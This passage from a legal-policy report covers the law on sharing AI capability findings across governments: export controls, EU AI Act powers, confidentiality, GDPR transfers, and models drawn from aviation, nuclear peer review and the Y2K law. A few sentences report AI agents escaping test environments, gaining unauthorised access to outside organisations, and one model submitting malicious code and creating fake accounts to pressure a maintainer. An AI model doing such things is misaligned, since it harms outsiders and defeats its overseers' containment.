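| Success rates and a general description of the tests | Probably not, since nobody can build an attack from them | Unlikely |
| The flaws in particular products | Possibly, if the detail would help someone write attack software | Usually unnecessary if the recipient fixes flaws or coordinates the fixing |
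| Step-by-step instructions for an attack | More likely | Often unnecessary under an exception for cybersecurity exports, subject to its conditions |
| Model weights | Not by name at present, but a letter could change that | Unnecessary unless Commerce has sent a letter |
| Remote access to the model | Traditionally not, though Commerce disagreed in June | The same |

The cybersecurity entries on the list cover software specially designed to create, deliver or control certain attack programs, and the technology for developing those programs. They exclude vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or for coordinating the fix, so that it gets fixed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre coordinates such work, whereas AISI mainly tests models. The developer would therefore take less legal risk by sending the flaws to the Centre and the success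 rates to AISI. Other, generally stricter controls apply to instructions for making a pathogen or a nuclear device.

Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest case of exportable technology, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the export control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it was rescinding the rule. Developers seldom need to send weights abroad, since foreign testers can usually test the model remotely.

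### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it may demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it may test the model under Article 92, with outside experts if it wishes. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

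During the dispute over Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said it would use these powers to get access "if needed", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The Act only partly suits that purpose. It allows the Commission to examine a model for compliance and risk, but doesn't entitle ENISA to use the model to find flaws in European hospitals. It also applies only to models on the EU market, so a developer might avoid it by keeping its most dangerous model out of Europe. If the Commission ordered a developer to provide access while Commerce demanded a licence for it, the developer might have to break one law or the other. This conflict could not have arisen in June, because the Commission did not yet have these powers.

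#### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It expressly protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. For a developer, these protections are better than an unpublished agreement with CAISI because they are law and anyone can read them.

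The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 has limits. It refers to an exception in the EU's trade secrets directive for people who reveal wrongdoing or exercise freedom of expression. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Article 78 does not require the developer's consent. Someone could request the report under the EU's rules on public access to documents, which protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. If officials leaked the report, the developer could seek damages in the EU courts, but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach and its loss.

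#### Serious incidents

Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

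A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2025, adds deadlines for the first report. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. The code therefore covers some breaches that fall below the threshold in California's SB 53.

The sample report describes no incident, so none of these deadlines applies. Under the code, signatories should also give the AI Office a detailed report on a new model's risks, normally by the day of its release. That report would include most of the test results, but it would probably arrive too late to give European waterworks six weeks to prepare.

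#### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of these powers concerns agents that left their test environments. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. 界面's *欧盟拟就AI智能体逃逸事件正式调查Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the incidents affected organisations in the EU.

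The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It could open formal proceedings in December, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the decision may slip into January.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies at all. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. An agent's escape during an internal test would seem to fall under this exclusion.

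The Commission could reply in several ways. If the company was already selling the model, the exclusion for work before release does not fit. Under the Act's preamble, developers of the most powerful models should also manage risks throughout a model's life, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, which they may learn before training ends. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The wording of that limit fits awkwardly here because neither company meant to test its agents on outsiders, but it would be odd if a test that involved outsiders kept its exemption only because the company had not planned to involve them.

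The Commission seems to have a fairly good case if the model is already on sale, and a weaker one if the developer has never released it, as in the sample report. If the exclusion is broad, the Commission cannot demand the test results until the model is released.

### Britain's voluntary route

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. For several years goodwill was enough. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic described giving both institutes access to its systems at various stages of development. This access came earlier than the AI Act clearly requires and gave the company time to act on what the testers found. A company also has less reason to involve its lawyers in every conversation when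 the tester cannot fine it.

Mythos 5.1 showed the drawback of this arrangement. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", as The Next Web reports, and called for compulsory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more models to stay in American hands because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If McBride is right, a British testing law would only partly help. Parliament could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but it could not overrule an American export letter, and the company might delay its British launch.

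Secrecy in Britain would depend mostly on the developer's agreement with AISI and the law of confidence, which allows a company to sue over the misuse of information it gave in confidence. The developer should also ask about the institute's security. AISI (2026) disclosed that in July, during its tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm and has since tightened its test environment. The episode shows that a developer lending a model to a foreign tester needs to agree in advance who contains an escape, who warns the victims and which country's regulator to notify.

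### Passing the report from one government to another

Britain may want to share the report with foreign partners. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries. An international network has linked the main ones since November 2024, but it works mostly on common testing methods, and its founding statement is not a treaty with binding rules on secrets. Britain and Canada went further in October, agreeing to share more information on frontier AI risks and to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of those two countries with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

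The definition of a trade secret hardly changes along the way, because members of the World Trade Organization accepted a common standard in 1994. The rules on releasing government records differ more:

| Holder of the report | Main protection from a public request | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
| US agency | Exemption 4 for confidential business information | No general balancing test, but the agency must foresee harm from release |
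| British government | Exemptions for information given in confidence and for commercial interests | Yes for commercial interests; for confidences, only through the defence that a court would allow |
| European Commission | Exception for commercial interests | Yes |
| Canadian government | Exemptions for trade secrets and for confidential technical information | No for trade secrets; yes for other confidential information, for example on public safety grounds |

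A requester can therefore try several countries and needs to succeed in only one. Britain and Canada both have separate exemptions for information that a foreign government gave them in confidence. These exemptions help when one institute sends the report to another, but may not when the developer sends each government its own copy.

Leaks are probably a greater danger than formal requests. Each institute adds staff, contractors and computers that an attacker could target, and the developer may not know that a third government has a copy. Intelligence services manage this risk through originator control, under which a recipient must ask the source before passing anything on. The developer should insist on the same rule, with itself rather than AISI as the source. It should also mark each copy so that it can trace a leak.

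If CAISI wants to forward the report itself, the Trade Secrets Act also applies. The Act has no exception for allies, so an American official needs legal authority to send a company's secrets to the British government. The simplest solution is for the developer to consent in writing and name the foreign institutes that may read the report.

### Sending personal data abroad

If the utility in the sample case is Dutch, the colleagues' names in its configuration file may also bring in the GDPR's rules on transfers. These apply in addition to the need for a legal ground for sharing. A company covered by the GDPR can send personal data outside the EU in three main ways:

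- to a place or group of recipients that the Commission has found to protect data adequately;
- under safeguards such as the Commission's standard contract clauses, after checking that the law of the destination does not undermine them;
- under a narrow exception, such as an important public interest that EU or national law recognises.

The EU's adequacy decision for Britain covers public bodies, so developers can easily send personal data to AISI. The decision for the United States covers only companies that join a certification scheme, and Canada's covers only commercial organisations, so neither CAISI nor Canada's AI institute is covered. An American developer with servers in Virginia may therefore find it easier to send a Dutch engineer's data to AISI than to CAISI.

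Standard clauses work poorly when the recipient is a government agency, because the agency may be unable to promise that its government's intelligence services will not access the data. The public interest exception could cover an urgent warning that has to name someone, but regulators read it narrowly and would not accept it for routine exchange. The Stored Communications Act also still applies to conversations. The developer can avoid most of these problems in the sample report by deleting the names.

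### What a treaty or memorandum could settle

Governments can sign a memorandum of understanding within weeks. The memorandum can name the people who receive urgent warnings, set common markings for secret information, require the source's consent before anyone passes a report on, and fix a date for deletion. It usually creates no binding obligations, and it cannot change a disclosure statute or the GDPR. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety testing in April 2024, but it did not prevent the White House from asking companies in September 2026 to keep models from AISI.

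A treaty could do more by giving American officials clear authority to share company secrets with an ally, supplying the confidentiality guarantee that Article 78 requires, and including enforceable data protection safeguards for transfers between public bodies. The parties could also promise not to require export licences for capability reports sent to named institutes. A 2019 agreement is a partial precedent. It allows American communications companies to answer British orders for users' messages in serious criminal cases, which US law had previously blocked. Congress first had to pass a statute, in 2018, and the agreement took effect only in 2022.

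Even a well-drafted treaty would leave some disputes unresolved. Governments almost always reserve the right to withhold information for national security, and the US government would give that reason for holding back another model like Mythos. A treaty would not entitle the developer to damages for a leak unless national law did. It would not oblige a company to report a finding unless each country passed a law requiring it.

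A developer six weeks from release cannot wait for any of this. It can sign its own confidentiality agreement with AISI. Before it has anything urgent to send, it can also ask the Commerce Department in writing whether test results without attack instructions need a licence.

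## The legal research that is still needed

A developer can ask the Commerce Department whether it needs an export licence, because one office administers those rules. For most of the other open questions, no single office can give an answer. Some need legal scholars to apply existing law to facts no court has considered, and others depend on how an agency plans to use its discretion. Companies and agencies could settle a few by contract. New legislation makes most sense where this work shows that current law leads to bad results.

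### Seven open questions

**When is a finding about a model's capabilities a trade secret?** The federal definition of a trade secret easily covers a detailed table of test results, but no court seems to have applied it to the bare fact that a model can do something dangerous. That fact may be valuable before the model's release, but customers could discover it within days of release. Trade secret scholars could analyse each part of a finding separately: the fact, the success rate, the prompts that elicited the capability, and the failed attempts. The prompts might stay secret long after the capability is public. This is ordinary legal analysis, and it would help developers avoid xAI's mistake of describing their secrets too vaguely.

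**May a federal agency warn a developer's rivals?** The Trade Secrets Act forbids disclosures unless a law authorises them, and nobody seems to have identified a statute that lets CAISI send one company's finding to another. The Commerce Department could ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. If the answer is no, CAISI will need the developer's consent unless Congress changes the law.

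**Which parts of a report are competitively sensitive?** Courts have standards for judging exchanges of prices and salaries, but have not applied them to the results of dangerous capability tests. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats shows the need for guidance. Agri Stats allegedly circulated data that helped meat producers raise prices and reduce output. The Frontier Model Forum could submit a mock capability report to the Justice Department for a business review letter. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the department has revived these letters with an "open invitation" to companies. Applicants must hand over "all relevant data" and anything else the department requests, which is a good reason to use a mock report.

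**Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?** Researchers could find out which developers use customers' conversations for their own purposes, because a California court treated such use as a reason the Act did not cover a company. A law school clinic could compare the main providers' terms in a few weeks. Another article on the Act's definitions would add little, since scholars have already set out the main arguments and only Congress or the courts can settle the question.

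**Can a promise from CAISI bind the rest of the government?** In Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill (1947), the Supreme Court held that anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority. If only CAISI signs a promise that no regulator will use a report, the promise might therefore not bind other regulators. Government contracts lawyers could draft a model agreement with a signature line for each agency whose promise matters, including the export control bureau and the FTC.

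**How can officials turn a classified finding into a usable warning?** Intelligence agencies already write "tearlines", shorter versions of secret reports for people with lower clearances or none. It is unclear how much detail a tearline about an AI model could keep, or how quickly officials could produce one. The TRAINS taskforce could find out by running an exercise in which cleared staff write a warning and engineers without clearances try to fix the model using only that text. If the engineers failed, the staff would add detail until the engineers succeeded or the secret was at risk.

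**Could one report satisfy American, European and British law?** Lawyers from all three jurisdictions would need to carry out a comparative study to answer this, and a standards body such as NIST could then publish the format. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a 2026 paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, recommends fixed categories instead of free text, because narratives tend to reveal who was involved. It would make each category broad enough to contain many reports, and vary the detail for the public, a court or someone reproducing the incident. This would work well for statistics but less well for a first warning, which may be the only report in its category. A short common report with separate annexes for personal data, computing figures and attack details seems more practical.

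### Finding out what lawyers have blocked

Public evidence about these legal obstacles comes mostly from Meserole's testimony and unnamed sources. Bloomberg Law, for example, attributed its account of information sharing through the Forum to "people familiar with the matter".

Guesses about why companies limit their cooperation also get repeated. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones, and Felstead suggested that this was "potentially" because they feared regulatory scrutiny. The International Center for Law & Economics then repeated the suggestion to the antitrust agencies as an illustration of the problem. The suggestion may be right, but a company also has obvious commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model away from its main competitor.

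A survey asking company lawyers about particular disclosures would help. It should cover what the safety staff wanted to send, who would have received it, which law the lawyers cited, and whether the lawyers stopped the disclosure, delayed it or removed parts. Many lawyers would refuse to answer, because their advice is privileged and plaintiffs suing the companies might demand the responses.

Researchers could get around this by showing lawyers invented reports, so that the lawyers would reveal nothing about real clients. For example, the reports could vary in whether they include a release date, whether they go to a rival or to CAISI, and whether they contain a customer's transcript, which makes eight versions. If 40 lawyers each judged all eight, the researchers would have 320 decisions and could estimate how much each feature affects approval.

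Company lawyers might exaggerate their caution if they thought the results would help win an antitrust exemption. The researchers should therefore show the same reports to outside lawyers with no AI clients, and ask safety staff separately how often they had given up on a disclosure before consulting anyone. A university could run the survey under its usual ethics rules, without money from the developers.

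The Frontier Model Forum could supply simpler evidence sooner. In May, it promised to publish more lessons from its information sharing "over the coming months". It could report how many warnings members proposed, how many they sent and the median time for legal approval, without describing the warnings themselves.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Pilots have good reason to hide their mistakes from a regulator that can suspend their licences. In April 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, started a voluntary programme for reporting safety problems. Within four months it had arranged for NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead.

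The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles safety reports. NASA stamps the time on the strip of the form that has the reporter's name, returns the strip as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It then removes anything that could identify the people involved, and reports urgent hazards to the FAA and others. NASA (2021) lists companies' names among the details it removes.

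A federal regulation bars the FAA from using these reports for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. NASA refers those reports to the authorities with the names included. When the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it generally waives any fine or suspension if the reporter did not act deliberately, sent the report within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

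*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this system as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU should separate AI incident reports from liability and have independent bodies investigate them. European aviation law already requires people to report incidents and protects those who do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* takes this as evidence that the law can require reports without punishing the people who make them.

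Keeping an AI developer anonymous would be much harder than keeping an airline anonymous. NASA can describe a near miss without identifying the airline because thousands of flights resemble one another. Only a few companies could have a model that breaks into pump controllers better than any earlier model, so rivals might soon guess which company was about to launch one. A capability report may also reveal the most valuable thing about a new product, whereas a pilot's account of misreading an instrument gives other airlines nothing to sell.

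CAISI could still copy two parts of the system. It could give developers a time-stamped receipt, which would help them prove what they knew before officials classified anything. The Commerce Department could also adopt a regulation barring its export control bureau from using the reports, as the FAA did for its own enforcement staff. The regulation would be more durable than a clause in a private agreement, though it would not bind the FTC.

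### Peer review among nuclear operators

In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time of the study, a team of about 20 people, including some from other operators, visited each site every two years. INPO graded plants from one to five and told chief executives the grades privately. It shared lessons with other plants without naming the site, but reported serious problems to the government regulator.

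The operators also had a financial reason to cooperate. Their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums for safer plants, and its board would have considered cancelling coverage for any company that left INPO.

Much of the system's secrecy came from its members' own rules, but freedom of information law protected what INPO gave the regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) describes the eight-year dispute over INPO reports that led the D.C. Circuit to adopt its easier test for information given voluntarily. The court voted seven to four to let the regulator withhold the reports. It treated them as voluntary even though the regulator could have demanded the information. A developer that shares findings with CAISI could make a similar argument, even if Congress later gives CAISI the power to compel reports.

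Peer review is riskier for AI developers than for the nuclear companies. The nuclear plants used a small number of known designs, so a visiting engineer learned few secrets. When the commission considered an INPO for oil drilling, a more varied industry, it found that executives would want assurances against antitrust claims. The head of the federal drilling regulator warned that inspections might expose proprietary technology. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the commission that "safety is not proprietary". That is plausible for a drilling procedure, but less so for a model's ability to find unknown flaws in software, because a security company would pay for that ability.

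Nuclear companies also believed that one bad accident could ruin all of them, but even there this belief has not persuaded every newcomer. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, though several others were considering it. An AI developer might even gain customers from a rival's accident.

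An AI inspection scheme should therefore employ its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from competitors. Insurers could help by asking for proof of an inspection, but they would need to know much more about the cost of AI accidents before they could set different premiums for inspected and uninspected companies.

### The Year 2000 law

In the late 1990s, many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and risked treating 2000 as 1900. Companies could help one another by exchanging test results and repairs, but feared lawsuits if they admitted a problem or gave bad advice. The U.S. Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) responded with four main protections:

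- In most private lawsuits, opponents could not use a labelled "readiness disclosure" against its maker to prove that its contents were true. Courts could lift this protection in cases of bad faith or fraud.
- People suing over a false statement about readiness generally had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the maker had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless.
- A federal agency could make a special request for information. Without the provider's consent, nobody could obtain the answers under FOIA, pass them to a third party or use them in a civil lawsuit.
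- Antitrust law did not apply to cooperation solely to prevent date failures, unless it led to a boycott, a division of markets or an agreement on prices or output.

The antitrust protection ended in July 2001, and Congress told courts to read it narrowly. The law is a closer model for capability reports than aviation or nuclear power because it covered test results and dealt with lawsuits, public records and antitrust law together. The special request is particularly useful because its ban on using the information in civil cases bound every federal agency. A promise from CAISI alone may not bind them all.

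The comparison with the year 2000 problem fails on secrecy. A company that admitted its payroll program would fail in 2000 told rivals little about how to build a better one, so the U.S. Congress could leave trade secret law unchanged. AI developers, however, would want the law to say expressly that sharing a finding does not end its protection. Companies could also post their date test results on public websites because no one was waiting to exploit the errors. An AI developer that published flaws in pump controllers would be helping attackers.

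The ban on passing answers to third parties would also mean that CAISI could collect a finding but would need the developer's permission to warn the waterworks. A new law should let the developer approve types of recipient in advance and allow an agency to warn others without approval in an emergency.

Congress would also have to decide how far to limit lawsuits. The 1998 rule barred the use of a disclosure to prove that its contents were true, but seems to have allowed its use to show that the company knew about a problem. That would be a sensible compromise for AI. A town suing over an attack would need other evidence of what the model could do, but could use the disclosure to show that the developer had received a warning.

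### Who is working on these questions

The difficulty has been known since at least 2023, when *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop, listed the problem of reporting incidents accurately while respecting intellectual property and users' privacy. The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure contains a one-sentence call for legal research and a question about how differences between countries' laws would affect sharing.

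Antitrust has since received the most attention. Felstead, at the Center for Law & AI Risk, plans to compare how American, European and Australian law would treat OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence. He also asks whether an auditor shared by several developers could count as a standard-setting body, in which case a statute would bring its standards work under the rule of reason. Both pieces of research would help more with agreements to pause than with ordinary warnings.

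Several think tanks want the antitrust agencies to answer the open legal questions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asks for safe harbors for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center wants more certainty about coordinating safety tests. Officials have been cautious. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in April that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

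Pfefferkorn, Pell and Salgado have done much of the research on the Stored Communications Act. Researchers seem to have published little by comparison on whether a finding is a trade secret or on how to rewrite classified warnings. Developers' lawyers may have good answers, but they have little reason to publish them.

### Where to start

The model agreement with CAISI should come first. Lawyers could draft it within weeks, and it would help the next developer that finds a danger shortly before release. If the agreement includes the developer's consent for CAISI to warn named rivals, CAISI can warn them without waiting for the Office of Legal Counsel. The Forum should request its business review letter at the same time, because an answer may take months.

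The survey should also start now, because the sponsors of the 2026 antitrust bill will probably have to reintroduce it in January. Unless Congress knows which disclosures lawyers refuse, it will be guessing at what to protect. If the lawyers mostly worry about losing trade secrets, an antitrust exemption will change little.

The trade secret analysis should come before the common report format, because the format's drafters need to know what to put in the annexes. The taskforce can run its exercise on classified warnings without waiting for either. The Stored Communications Act is less urgent for capability reports, because developers can usually replace a customer's conversation with a test of their own. The Act matters much more to companies that exchange account data to stop distillation.

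Broader legislation should wait for at least the survey and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. Congress should give any new protection an end date, as it did in 1998, because it will have little experience of how companies use such a law. The repeated lapses of CISA 2015 are a reason to set that date several years away.
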